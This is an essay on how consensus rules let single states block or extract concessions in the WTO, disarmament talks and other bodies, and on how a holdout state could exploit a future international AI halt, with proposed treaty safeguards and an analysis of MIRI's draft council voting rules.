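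The diplomats said that officials from rich countries also bypassed Geneva and put pressure on ministries in poorer ones. These officials portrayed the poorer countries' ambassadors as working against them and asked for some of the ambassadors to be withdrawn. New instructions from the capital can end an objection even if the text stays the same. B. L. Das, a former Indian ambassador to the GATT, wrote that delegates often hold firm almost until the end and then "remain sullenly silent", because the immediate consequences of blocking seem worse than the later burden of the obligations.

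Most of Kwa's witnesses are anonymous, and her publisher, Focus on the Global South, campaigns against the WTO's way of working. Das's account is more credible because he wrote under his own name. A government may also drop an objection because others have persuaded it or offered it something. At the Doha conference, the ACP states accepted a new trade round and received a waiver to keep their tariff preferences in Europe. Kwa's interviews make it hard to believe that pressure was rare, but they can't show how often it decided the outcome.

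### Who writes the text

A few governments usually settle the hard points before the whole membership sees them. At the WTO they do this in "green room" meetings, named after a conference room at its headquarters. One diplomat interviewed by Kwa listed the usual participants as the United States, the European Union, Japan, Canada, a few other rich countries and some of the larger developing ones, such as Brazil, India and South Africa. Until shortly before the interview, none of the least developed countries had been invited.

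Everyone else then receives a text that the powerful members have already accepted. A small state can still object, but to change one clause it has to threaten the whole bargain. According to another delegate, a new draft arrived on a Saturday before Doha. By Monday, 20 developing countries had signed a letter asking for changes, but the chair refused.

Steinberg concludes that the United States and the European Community, the EU's predecessor, dominated agenda-setting. He explains that they kept a rule that seems to limit them because consensus discussions give powerful states information they use to prepare proposals, presumably including how much each government will tolerate. He calls the arrangement "organized hypocrisy" because it treats states as formally equal while outcomes reflect their power.

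Small groups are practical, since 166 governments cannot draft a paragraph together. They are also much fairer when they include someone who speaks for the poorest members. But a representative can agree to something that a member outside the room would have refused.

States also lose their say when they miss a meeting, because only members who are present can object. Some WTO members have no permanent mission in Geneva. In July 2024, the General Council's chair held a retreat on decision-making, including the future of members' veto, and 122 of the 164 members at the time attended. The retreat took no decisions, but at a formal meeting the 42 absent members would have been counted as consenting.

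### The single undertaking of 1994

The most far-reaching use of market power came at the end of the Uruguay Round, the talks from 1986 to 1994 that created the WTO. Until then, a GATT member could usually refuse new rules and keep its old rights. Most developing countries had not joined the separate codes that the previous round produced in 1979 on subjects such as subsidies and technical standards. A diplomat told Kwa that others often derided the poorest members as "free riders".

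The Uruguay Round ended in a "single undertaking", which required each government to accept either almost all the new agreements, including those on services and intellectual property, or none of them. A government could still have refused the whole package if that had meant keeping the GATT as it was.

The drafters removed that option by putting the GATT's rules into a legally separate treaty, GATT 1994, which was part of the WTO package. The large economies could then join the WTO, withdraw from the 1947 agreement and have no further obligations under it to countries that had not joined the WTO. The 1947 agreement ended for everyone at the end of 1995.

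The American negotiators had been considering such a move for years. The trade bulletin SUNS (1990) reported in October 1990 that they had suggested a new comprehensive agreement that involved withdrawing from the GATT. The European Community called this unwise at that stage, mainly because it would distract from the substance of the talks, but conceded that it would avoid some legal complications.

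Every state kept its right to refuse, but refusing now meant losing guaranteed access to the largest markets rather than keeping the old rules as before. The large economies had changed the default outcome of the bargaining, most of all for the countries that depended on them.

All 128 GATT members eventually joined the WTO. That is what one would expect if they had no real choice, but some of them also had good reasons to want the package. It promised to phase out quotas on textiles, and it gave weaker states a court in which to challenge stronger ones. (The United States has since disabled the appeals stage of that court.)

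Steinberg's account fits 1994 better than it fits the years since. The United States and Europe never concluded the Doha Round, which began in 2001. China, India and Brazil had become large enough to refuse, and leaving the WTO would have harmed the United States and Europe much more than leaving the old GATT did. The failure is consistent with the claim that power decides outcomes, because the new blockers were powerful too, but it suggests that two large economies can no longer decide them alone.

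### Who has blocked, and what they got

No one seems to have published a count of objections by size of state. Making one would be hard because governments drop many objections in private, and a government that fears reprisals may never raise one. The known cases still allow a rough comparison.

| Objector | Did it stop the decision? | Did it get what it wanted in exchange? |
|---|---|---|
| Malta, closing document of a Helsinki-process conference, 1983 | For several weeks | No |
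| Mexico and Pakistan, digital duties, 1998 | No | Not known |
| ACP and African states, talks on investment and other new subjects, 2003 | Yes | They mainly wanted to stop the talks |
| Pakistan, fissile material talks, since 2009 | Yes | No |
| Bolivia, climate agreement, 2010 | No, the chair overruled it | No |
| India, customs agreement, 2014 | For four months | In part |
| United States, appeals judges, since 2017 | Yes | It has not named a price |
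| Armenia and Azerbaijan, OSCE budget, until 2025 | Yes, with others | Yes, the Minsk structures closed |
| Brazil, digital duties, 2026 | Yes | No |

Malta held out for a conference on Mediterranean security after the other 34 states had accepted the text, but gave way without getting the conference. Armenia and Azerbaijan did better, probably because they asked for the same thing and the others could grant it without giving up much once the two had made peace with each other.

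Small states have had their clearest success at the WTO by acting in a coalition. In Doha in 2001, India resisted negotiations on four new subjects, including investment and competition policy. Ministers compromised by agreeing that negotiations would need a decision by "explicit consensus" at their next conference. The wording helped opponents because a delegation's silence would no longer count as agreement.

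At the next conference, in Cancún in September 2003, a large group of African, Caribbean, Pacific and least developed countries refused to start talks on the new subjects, and the conference broke up. The Wire also attributes the breakdown to those subjects. In 2004, members dropped three of the four from the round, keeping only customs procedures, which later became the subject of the Trade Facilitation Agreement.

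The same conference showed that a veto does little for a state that needs something from a large one. Benin, Burkina Faso, Chad and Mali asked rich countries to stop subsidising cotton, which pushed down the price their own farmers received. They could refuse to launch talks on investment, but that did not make the US Congress cut payments to American cotton growers. They later obtained a promise of deep cuts as part of the Doha Round, but members never finished the round.

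Joining a coalition did not protect every member. Brazil, India, China and others had formed a group of about 20 to oppose a joint American and European text on farm trade. Within weeks of the Cancún meeting, Colombia, Peru, Costa Rica and several other Latin American members had left. These governments were negotiating trade agreements with the United States, or hoped to, and it had sharply criticised the group. The coalition survived because Brazil, India and China could withstand American displeasure.

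A large state can also use its veto to stop a weaker state from exercising its rights. Venezuela asked for a WTO panel on American trade restrictions. Members must set up such a panel unless all of them, including the complainant, agree not to, so the United States could not block it directly. Instead, Van den Bossche reports, the United States refused to approve the agenda, and the meeting could not take place.

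Chairs sometimes overrule powerful states, but they have more to fear from overruling a state that can and will retaliate. At the 2012 climate conference in Doha, the president declared decisions adopted despite Russia's protest. The following June, Russia, Belarus and Ukraine kept one of the climate convention's permanent bodies from adopting an agenda, so it did no formal work during its two-week session.

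### Mexico's complaint

Whether a veto protects the weak depends heavily on what happens without an agreement. In trade talks, a poor country that fears new obligations is often content to have no agreement. In disarmament talks, a country without nuclear weapons usually wants one, and the states that have the weapons can wait.

Mexico told the UN in October 2024 that the veto over procedure in the Conference on Disarmament served "always the interests of a few States", as quoted by Ebo and Prizeman. The record largely supports Mexico, since China, Russia, the United States and Pakistan have all obstructed talks at different times, and all four are nuclear-armed. Pakistan would answer that it is the weaker party in its rivalry with India, and that without a veto a majority could lock its disadvantage into a treaty. Both can be right, because the rule protects Pakistan from that majority but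 leaves Mexico no leverage over Pakistan.

Countries like Mexico can win votes in the General Assembly. In one recent session, its disarmament committee adopted 63 drafts, 49 of them by vote, according to Ebo and Prizeman. But Assembly resolutions are mostly recommendations, and the nuclear powers can ignore them.

### What majority voting would change

On this evidence, formal equality helps small states block decisions more than it helps them obtain the ones they want. It works best when they act together, prefer the default outcome and don't depend on the states they are resisting. A small state that opposes a large trading partner alone has a much weaker veto than the rules imply, although the large state must still make an effort or offer favours to overcome it.

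Under majority voting with one vote per state, a single small state would lose that veto, but a group could keep one. If all 166 WTO members voted, 56 could defeat a proposal that needed two-thirds and 42 could defeat one that needed three-quarters. The ACP group has 64 members, so it could block either if it stayed united, but it often wouldn't. According to Trade β Blog, 40 of its members have joined the investment agreement that the group's own paper treats warily.

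A vote would not necessarily bind the losers to new rules. South Centre explains that most WTO amendments that change members' rights and obligations take effect once two-thirds of members accept them, and bind only the members that accept. However, ministers can decide by a three-quarters majority that a member that refuses an amendment must leave the WTO or get the ministers' consent to stay. It is hard to imagine members using that power against the United States, but a small state might have to take the threat seriously.

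Small states would gain from majority voting where the majority can deliver the benefit itself. A vote in Yaoundé could have adopted the decision on special treatment for the least developed countries, which ministers instead sent back to Geneva as a draft when the talks on digital duties failed. A diplomat cited by Kwa said that in 1999 most members had favoured Supachai Panitchpakdi of Thailand for director-general. The United States and others preferred Mike Moore of New Zealand, several small countries changed sides under pressure, and the two men each served three years. Supachai might have won an early vote. But a vote could not have lowered American cotton subsidies, because only the United States could carry out that decision.

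Voting would also change which states come under pressure. Under consensus, a large state that wants a decision has to win over the last objector, so it concentrates its pressure on that state's government. Under majority rule, it can leave its firmest opponents alone and seek votes from states that are easier to persuade, so those opponents would face less pressure but lose more often.

If members began to use their votes, large economies might reject one vote each and ask for votes weighted by trade or money. Small states would then have less influence than they have now, even given the pressure they already face. Changing the consensus rule requires every member's acceptance, so any small state can block the change if it can withstand the pressure to agree.

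## How could a state hold the lifting of an AI halt hostage?

The organisations discussed so far have long records of blocked decisions, but an AI halt has no such record because no government has agreed to a halt. By late 2026 some people who build AI were asking for slower progress, but few people with power over AI development wanted it to stop.

In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. In September, Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers should slow down so that safety work could keep up. In November, he set out principles for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

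Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Within hours, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. But Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", a passage Lifland (2026) quotes with disapproval in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown.

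Governments have promised much less. The United States and China agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the dialogue had begun and that each side could warn the other of serious incidents (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). The same month, President Trump told a summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). Six American companies have signed a voluntary accord with the White House, but the steps listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) are auditors and internal controls, not a halt.

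Campaigners and researchers have drafted the proposals for an AI halt. PauseAI (2024) wants a treaty signed by every member of the UN. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a halt led by the United States and China. The halt is meant to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, until developers can build it safely, which could take decades. The paper suggests conditions for lifting the halt, such as a years-long record of success in AI safety research and broad agreement among experts that the methods work, but leaves the details open.

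If an AI halt continues until its members agree by consensus to end it, one member's objection is enough to keep it going.

### Three kinds of blocker

A state that is behind in AI gains from the delay itself, because it can build data centres, train engineers and learn to reproduce the leaders' existing work while they are paused. It would rather the halt continued, so by the earlier test it is objecting on the merits, even if its reasons are selfish. It will agree to lift the halt only if someone offers it something it values more than the extra time.

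A state with little stake in AI has no such reason to wait. If it has no large AI developers, it might consent in return for a loan or cheap computing time. MIRI already suggests offering poorer countries technical help and access to the members' computing clusters to get them to join. A government that received something for joining may expect something for agreeing to lift the halt. But it may also accept a small payment from a laggard to keep objecting, which would let the laggard stay silent.

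Small payments also add up. If all 193 UN members belonged to the halt and each independently had the 2% chance of blocking used earlier, the chance that none would block would be about 2%.

A state could refuse to lift the halt until a rival made a concession on another subject. The United States and China already want such concessions from each other. On 16 November 2026 the Trump administration restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres, and Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the most advanced that China could buy, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China might refuse to let training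 resume until the United States relaxed these controls. The United States could likewise refuse until China did more for American farmers, which Trump said before the Shenzhen meeting that he would request.

A demand for chips would be open linkage, because a state's chips largely determine what it gains when training resumes. A demand about soybeans, or about sanctions over a war, would be hostage-taking. Making concessions to China would be awkward because it would be both a laggard and a rival. Chips might win its consent, but they would also help it catch up, which the leaders would be bargaining to prevent.

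### How a block might unfold

Suppose a halt has 40 members and has lasted four years. A scientific panel reports that researchers have met the agreed safety criteria, and the leading states propose to let training resume in stages. Thirty-nine members accept this, but the fortieth, whose banks have been under American sanctions for a decade, asks for more time.

Its ambassador praises the panel's work. He points out that no test can show how a model more capable than any yet built will behave, and he asks for another year of study. Nobody can call the request unreasonable. The leaders offer two more rounds of tests. These go well, but the ambassador then raises a different doubt, much as American officials kept finding new conditions for Iraq.

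Meanwhile the delay is costing the leaders money. Their chips are ageing, their investors are impatient, and there are rumours of a secret project in a country outside the halt. Over dinner, a deputy minister from the fortieth state tells an American envoy that his government would find it easier to trust the panel if four of its banks could use dollars again. He puts nothing in writing. The United States lifts the sanctions on the banks after what it calls a routine review. At the next meeting the ambassador says that the extra tests have reassured his government, and the decision passes with its text unchanged.

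The public record would show only a careful government that changed its mind. France's motive was easier to see in the Libya case because France publicly explained its change of position.

### When a laggard would sell

The state in that story was always going to settle, but a laggard might not. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a laggard is 24 months behind when the halt begins and closes eight months of the gap each year, so that it draws level after three years. For each month of the gap that closes, the laggard gains 1 point and the leaders lose 1. Each side also loses 2 points for each year of the halt, because neither can build better models for its own hospitals and factories.

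If members could safely lift the halt after one year, the gap would be 16 months. By blocking for two more years, the laggard would gain 16 and lose 4, so it would want at least 12 in return for its consent. The leaders would lose 20, so they would offer at most 20.

| Length of halt so far | Gap left | Least the laggard would accept | Most the leaders would pay | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
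| 1 year | 16 months | 12 | 20 | 16 |
| 2 years | 8 months | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| 3 years | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In this example, some concession would always persuade the laggard to consent to lifting the halt, and the concession needed shrinks as it catches up. After three years it has nothing more to gain from waiting. Delay then harms both sides equally, so under the earlier bargaining formula the laggard can expect nothing in return for its consent.

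Now suppose the laggard values each month at 2, perhaps because it fears that a government with much better AI could disarm it. After one year it would want at least 28, but the leaders would still offer no more than 20, so it would refuse every offer until it caught up. With these figures, a deal is possible only if a month is worth 1.5 or less to the laggard.

Distrust could also prevent a sale. Once training resumes, the laggard cannot restore the halt, so the leaders might stop delivering what they had promised. India had the same worry about the WTO's customs agreement. If the laggard valued each month of the halt at 1 but expected to receive only half of any payment, it would want a promise of 24 after the first year, but leaders who meant to keep their word would offer no more than 20.

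The laggard has no reason to block if the halt freezes research and chip stocks equally. After ten years, the gap would still be 24 months. The laggard would lose 2 and gain nothing from each further year, so it would want the halt to end as much as the leaders did. The freeze wouldn't have to be perfect, because in this example blocking leaves the laggard worse off if the gap closes by less than two months a year.

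A ban on large training runs alone would not achieve this. Scher and colleagues would prohibit any run that uses more than 10^24 calculations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took. But they cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a laggard could train a model as good as R1 within the limit after about 15 months.

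They would therefore restrict research too, and check on it through whistleblowers, intelligence work and interviews with researchers. They think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Their draft is looser on chips, tracking new ones but not stopping their production. A laggard could therefore keep adding to its stock for permitted uses and start again from a stronger position.

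Even under an equal freeze, a laggard may want the halt to continue because it expects the leaders to pull further ahead once training resumes. This fear would be stronger if AI systems could build their own successors. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei thinks this may be possible soon.

The state that is behind may also refuse to join a halt that would keep it behind, as Pakistan refused to negotiate a treaty that would have preserved India's larger stocks. Muhammad Amir asks in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, whether Beijing would pause while American firms held a lead. Letting the lagging state catch up might persuade it to join, but would also give it a reason to prolong the halt later.

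### How far behind is China?

The 24-month gap in the example is closer to that of the next state after China, which Scher and colleagues think would need "a couple of years" to catch up if both the United States and China stopped. Estimates for China are shorter. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei's second essay says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead.

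If China were six to 12 months behind and narrowed the gap by eight months each year, it would catch up in nine to 18 months. In a halt lasting many years, it would therefore lose this reason to block well before anyone proposed to resume training, though a third state might still be catching up.

But nobody knows how fast a laggard would close the gap during a halt. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind American ones if they could not follow American work so closely. A halt would leave them the leaders' existing models to learn from but no new ones, so they might catch up quickly at first and then slow down.

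The size of the gap is also uncertain. Outsiders can compare only the models that companies release, and Anthropic has paused the general release of its new frontier models. The gap in chips can also be larger than the gap in models. Bessent said that Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind", though he was defending the export controls meant to keep them there. If he is right, China could gain more from a halt that let it keep improving its chips than one would expect from the gap in models.

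A government decides whether to block based on the gap it thinks exists. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian found that nobody she spoke to in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough. She argues that Americans judge China's progress by many things besides the capabilities of its models, some of them irrelevant or misleading. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. That belief could make China want a longer halt, even if it were wrong.

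### Telling a doubt from a pretext

A safety doubt makes a good pretext because it is very hard to refute. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals for AI treaties, many of which rely on tests of a model's abilities, and reports that researchers generally regard such testing as an immature science. Changing the wording of a question can significantly change a model's results, and nobody can foresee every way in which a model might do harm. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that tests cannot currently certify a system as safe. A state can therefore always ask for one more test and truthfully say that the last one left some doubt.

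Scholefield and colleagues contrast researchers who would look for tests that clearly show a model is dangerous with others who want developers to provide positive evidence that it is safe. The conditions that Scher and colleagues suggest follow the second approach, which makes sense if a mistake could kill a great many people. But it means that an objector needs no evidence. A requirement for broad agreement among experts is especially easy to dispute, because a government can usually find an expert who disagrees.

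Here too, a government's conduct is better evidence of its motives than its arguments are. A government with a real doubt should be able to say in advance what result would remove it, and then accept that result. A hostage-taker would rather not commit itself, because the result might arrive before the concession it wants. A government's response to an offer is also evidence, because one that seriously believed resumption would kill its citizens would not change its mind in exchange for chips.

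A government with a mild doubt, however, might trade away its objection. It could sincerely prefer to wait another year because of a small risk, but accept that risk if the United States lifted its sanctions. The other members could not tell this government from one that had invented its doubt, since both would drop the objection in return for the same concession.

If the members dismiss a sound objection to lifting the halt, they may cause the disaster that they stopped training to avoid. Giving in to a pretext is a much smaller mistake, which loses them a concession or a year. They therefore have good reason to treat a doubtful objection as sincere, and a hostage-taker can exploit that.

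### Who would welcome a block?

Some people would welcome one state keeping the halt in place. Lifland's group believes it will take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small. Scher and colleagues want an agreement that allows for a long halt, and think even five years might not be enough. PauseAI says that if nobody ever learns to make such systems safe, nobody should ever train them. Governments under commercial pressure could well declare the safety criteria met too early, and a rule that lets one unconvinced state stop them might prevent a catastrophe.

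This is a good argument for making a halt hard to lift, but it doesn't justify relying on hostage-takers, because neither they nor laggards would base their objections on the evidence about risk. A hostage-taker would block even safe training until it got the concession it wanted, then let even dangerous training resume. A laggard would stop objecting once it had caught up, whether or not the safety research was finished.

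### The threat to leave

The leaders could also leave the halt or cheat, which limits what a blocker can demand. Scher and colleagues expect that world leaders may one day have to weigh the danger that someone else is secretly building superintelligence against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building it themselves. If leaving were worth 60 to the others and nothing to the blocker, the payment of 44 in the earlier example would fall to 14.

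But a halt needs to make leaving difficult. Under MIRI's terms, a state that withdraws must spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters. If it then races to build superintelligence, the other members may respond with sanctions, cyberattacks or the seizure of its hardware. A leader that kept to those terms would have little left to resume training with. If leaving were worth only 10 to the others, the blocker could expect 39. The rules that make leaving a halt difficult would therefore also let a blocker demand more for agreeing to lift it.

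A leader that trained models in secret would lose less from the delay and have less reason to make concessions to win consent. But if the other members found out, the objector would have a sincere reason to keep the halt in place and would no longer need a pretext.

Threats to leave the agreement would work best against a minor state. If the United States and China both wanted to resume AI development, they could leave together and make a new agreement without the state blocking them. If one of them were the blocker, the other could leave only by starting a race with its closest competitor. The blocker would have little reason to believe that threat unless the other side seemed confident of winning, and a lead of six to 12 months might not be enough to give it that confidence.

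## Which procedural safeguards would limit a hostage-taker's leverage over an AI halt?

The fortieth state in the earlier story could ask for sanctions relief because the leaders needed its consent and had no date after which they could act without it. It also never had to explain its doubts in terms of the agreed safety criteria. The treaty's drafters could change all of this, but some of the remedies would also weaken a state with a sound safety objection, because it uses the same procedures as a hostage-taker.

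### A vote on a fixed date

The treaty could require a vote if members had not reached consensus within, say, 60 days of the scientific panel's report. One objector could then delay the end of the halt but not prevent it. In the earlier bargaining example, a blocker could expect 44 if the others would never vote and only 5 if they were certain to vote. The vote would have to be automatic, because members of consensus bodies seldom use an optional one. Van den Bossche gives Ecuador's accession to the WTO in 1996 as a rare exception.

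A fixed date doesn't help against a blocker with enough allies to win the vote, or against a state that could wreck the halt by leaving it. It also gives the majority a reason to ignore even good objections, since governments that are sure of their votes can wait out the 60 days.

### Majority rule for procedure

States could decide timetables, chairs and the order of business by majority vote and keep consensus for matters of substance. Ebo and Prizeman suggest that states consider this for disarmament talks, especially where a member uses procedure to keep discussion from starting. They also suggest sorting substantive decisions into "tiers", with consensus required for decisions that governments must carry out at home and a lower threshold for political declarations.

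Those tiers would work badly for an AI halt. A decision to lift the halt might fall into the lower tier because it would not oblige an objecting state to do anything, yet it could be the most dangerous decision the members ever made. The tiers would have to depend on the risk a decision creates as well as the duties it imposes.

Ebo and Prizeman also recommend that states take a more positive view of outcomes with broad majority support, particularly when consensus would produce only a very weak text, and that they look at who abstained. Abstentions would matter in a halt because if 21 members voted to resume training and 19 abstained, the result would be a poor basis for going ahead, even with no votes against.

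Those who control procedure can also gain control over substance. WTO ministers must approve their conference agenda by consensus, but Naidu points out that since 2005 the agenda has not listed substantive issues by name. The director-general circulates a separate document "for information", which determines which issues get ministerial sessions and who leads them. Ahead of the Yaoundé conference, the chair of the General Council also expected members to secure consensus among themselves before bringing him new text for the ministers' declaration, which a small delegation would struggle to do.

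In a halt, a majority with similar freedom might choose which tests the panel considered, or give an objector two days to answer a 600-page report. The treaty should therefore list which matters count as procedure and exclude the choice of tests.

### Reasons that refer to the criteria

The treaty could also require an objector to name the safety criterion it thinks researchers have not met, give its evidence, and state what result would satisfy it.

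WTO members have debated a much weaker version of this. In May 2024 eight members, later joined by a ninth, circulated a draft decision on "responsible consensus", Third World Network reported. A few countries had held up deals on agriculture and fisheries at a ministerial conference earlier that year, according to Inside Trade's *WTO group proposes decision-making by ‘responsible consensus’*. *responsible consensus you cannot be serious*, from the British trade research centre CITP, says the proposal would change members' "mindset" but not WTO law.

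Members discussed the idea at their retreat that July. The WTO's *Takeaways and follow up suggestions* includes a recommendation that members who cannot join a consensus explain why in "a straightforward and transparent manner". WTTL's *decision making review report*, also about the WTO, recommends that objectors give official reasons and that members keep to the questions at hand.

The African Group and the African, Caribbean and Pacific states call any change to consensus a "non-negotiable red line", according to South Centre's *MC14 Mapping of WTO Reform Submissions* (2026). Their worry is reasonable, because someone would have to decide which objections were irresponsible, and small states may doubt that they would have much say in the decision.

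Larger members have not pressed the idea consistently. According to Third World Network, the United States had earlier said members could adopt decisions by responsible consensus, but in May 2024 it recalled that Congress had told its Uruguay Round negotiators to preserve consensus. China called the proposal and the opposing paper complementary. WTTL's *WTO Retreat Yields no Consensus on Consensus* quotes one participant in the retreat calling the whole discussion "a waste of an effort". Kanth reports that at Yaoundé in March 2026, the United States, India, Pakistan, Bangladesh and Paraguay opposed reports on WTO reform that covered subjects including decision-making.

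The WTO's call for responsible consensus is weak because members have no agreed standard for a good objection and lose nothing by ignoring the call. A halt treaty could provide both a standard and a penalty, since it would already contain safety criteria and an objection that named none of them would not count. An official would check only whether the objection was relevant, not whether it was right, so a majority could not dismiss a safety doubt by calling it irresponsible.

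This would rule out an open demand for sanctions relief. It wouldn't detect a pretext, since the ambassador in the story could easily have named a criterion. But he would also have had to say at the start which test result would satisfy him, so the first good round of tests would have ended his objection or shown that it was about something else.

A duty to give reasons favours governments that can afford experts to write them. It could also exclude a sincere warning about a danger that the drafters of the criteria did not foresee. One remedy would be to count an objection outside the criteria if, for example, five members supported it.

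### Decisions on a state's own compliance

A state accused of training models in secret should not be able to block the finding that it cheated, or trade its consent for concessions, so the treaty could exclude it from that decision. If the other members still had to agree unanimously, one ally could protect it by blocking the finding, as Belarus could protect Russia in the OSCE. Exclusion also gives states a reason to make false accusations, because an accusation could remove an opponent before an important vote. The exclusion should therefore apply only to the finding on compliance, not to the decision on lifting the halt.

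The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further. If one member asks for a "challenge inspection" of another, the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the organisation's executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. Neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. No state asked for such an inspection in the Convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well the rule would work under pressure.

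### Reverse consensus

Under reverse consensus, a decision takes effect unless every member agrees to stop it. The WTO's founders adopted this rule for disputes because, under the earlier trade agreement, a government that lost a case could block the ruling. Since 1995, members have had to adopt a panel's ruling unless one side appeals or all members, including the winner, agree not to adopt it. The same rule covers setting up panels and authorising retaliation.

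The founders left the appointment of appeals judges to ordinary consensus, so the United States could disable the appeals court by blocking appointments, even though it could not block the court's rulings.

Reverse consensus could mean that an AI halt would end once the panel found the criteria met, unless all 40 members agreed to continue it. A hostage-taker could no longer demand concessions for letting the halt end. But a single reckless government could insist on resuming against the wishes of the other 39. States would also shift their bargaining to the panel's membership, because a state that could not block the panel's finding might still block the appointment of the panel's scientists.

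The rule is much safer for inspections than for resumption, because a mistaken inspection wastes some time and may expose some commercial secrets, while a mistaken resumption could be irreversible.

### Budgets, posts and packages

A halt would need inspectors working every day, so a state could threaten it by blocking their budget or the appointment of their director. The treaty could provide that the last budget continues until members agree on a new one, and that officials stay until their successors arrive. The OSCE operated for five years on a continuing budget, but inflation cut its value by about a fifth, so the amount should rise with prices.

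A state that likes the current director could then keep them in office by blocking every successor. Drafters could limit this by having a deputy take over after a year, or by letting a majority choose the successor.

The treaty could also require that any decision to lift the halt be made in a text that covers nothing else. At Yaoundé, the WTO's reform plan failed partly because its adoption depended on a deal about digital duties. A separate text would prevent that kind of formal link, though two governments could still make a private bargain.

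The drawback is that packages sometimes help everyone, as in the earlier tariff cut and fishing agreement example. A majority could also adopt the part it wanted and then fail to deliver what it had promised in return, which is what India feared after the Bali conference. Any promise about what happens when the halt ends should therefore be in the treaty from the start.

### Paying laggards on a schedule

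A laggard has a reason to prolong a halt while it catches up. The treaty could offset this by promising the laggard a benefit, such as computing time, on the day the halt ends.

The benefit would have to fall over time to remove the laggard's incentive to wait. In the earlier example, the laggard gained 6 points overall from each extra year until it drew level after three years. If it could collect a benefit of 14 whenever the halt ended, it would do best to wait two more years and end up with 26.

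| Halt ends after | Benefit paid | Gain from waiting since year 1 | Total for the laggard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| 2 years | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| 3 years | 0 | 12 | 12 |

The laggard would now prefer an early end by only 1 point a year, so it would have little reason to press for resumption before researchers had met the criteria. The leaders would also be willing to make the payments, since they would have given as much as 20 points after one year and 10 after two.

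The schedule would fail if the laggard valued catching up twice as much, as in the earlier variant. It would do nothing about a state blocking for an unrelated reason. States might also exaggerate how far behind they were in order to qualify. If the laggard doubted that the leaders would deliver the benefit, a third party could hold it in advance.

Published proposals do not set a benefit for the day a halt ends. Scher and colleagues suggest benefits for joining a halt, and *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) includes a draft promise to cooperate "in good-faith" on sharing the benefits of safe AI.

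### MIRI's council of fifteen

MIRI has produced two versions of its draft agreement, with very different decision rules. The first, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by two of the institute's leaders. It would create an agency run by a director-general and overseen by a 15-member council, and nobody would have a veto. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each have a seat, and members serving two-year terms would hold the other ten.

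Article III of *If Anyone Builds It* sets the rules for changing technical limits, such as how much computation a training run may use. The council seeks consensus for 24 hours. If members still disagree, "a vote will be taken", and a majority of those present and voting decides. The fixed deadline avoids a common weakness of fallback votes, because no chair has to judge whether members have exhausted their efforts to agree. A day is enough time in an emergency but far too little to examine a claim that more powerful models are now safe.

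The council can meet only if two-thirds of its members attend, which means ten.

| Members who attend and vote | Votes needed to pass a change |
|---|---|
| 15 | 8 |
| 12 | 7 |
| 10 | 6 |
| 9 or fewer | No decision possible |

With fifteen members and a quorum of ten, six members can stop any decision by staying away, even though they would lose the vote nine to six if they attended. A lone hostage-taker could not do this. The quorum also allows a minority to make decisions. If only ten members attended, six could change the limits for the whole world, or fewer if some of the ten abstained.

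Such a quorum is not unusual. The *Summary of WG on Conv. Amendment* (2015) from ICCAT, which manages Atlantic tuna fishing, contains a draft rule with a two-thirds quorum and a two-thirds vote if consensus fails. MIRI's council could avoid both problems by requiring eight votes in favour however many members attended. Staying away would then have the same effect as voting no.

The first draft makes tightening limits faster than loosening them, but not easier to sustain. If waiting would pose a security risk, the director-general can immediately change the training limits, the size at which a chip cluster needs monitoring, or the boundaries of banned research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it by the same majority needed to loosen a limit. Six absentees could therefore also let an emergency restriction lapse. The draft contains no rule on whether the director-general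 could impose the same change again on day 31.

Oddly, the council would need more votes to grant a narrow exemption than to loosen the training limit for everyone. Under *Article IV* of If Anyone Builds It, an exemption for something like medical technology needs two-thirds of the council, and the director-general must judge the activity safe. Raising the limit for everyone needs only a simple majority and doesn't require anyone to judge it safe. The director-general must propose the change, which offers some protection, but two-thirds of the council can remove a director-general who refuses.

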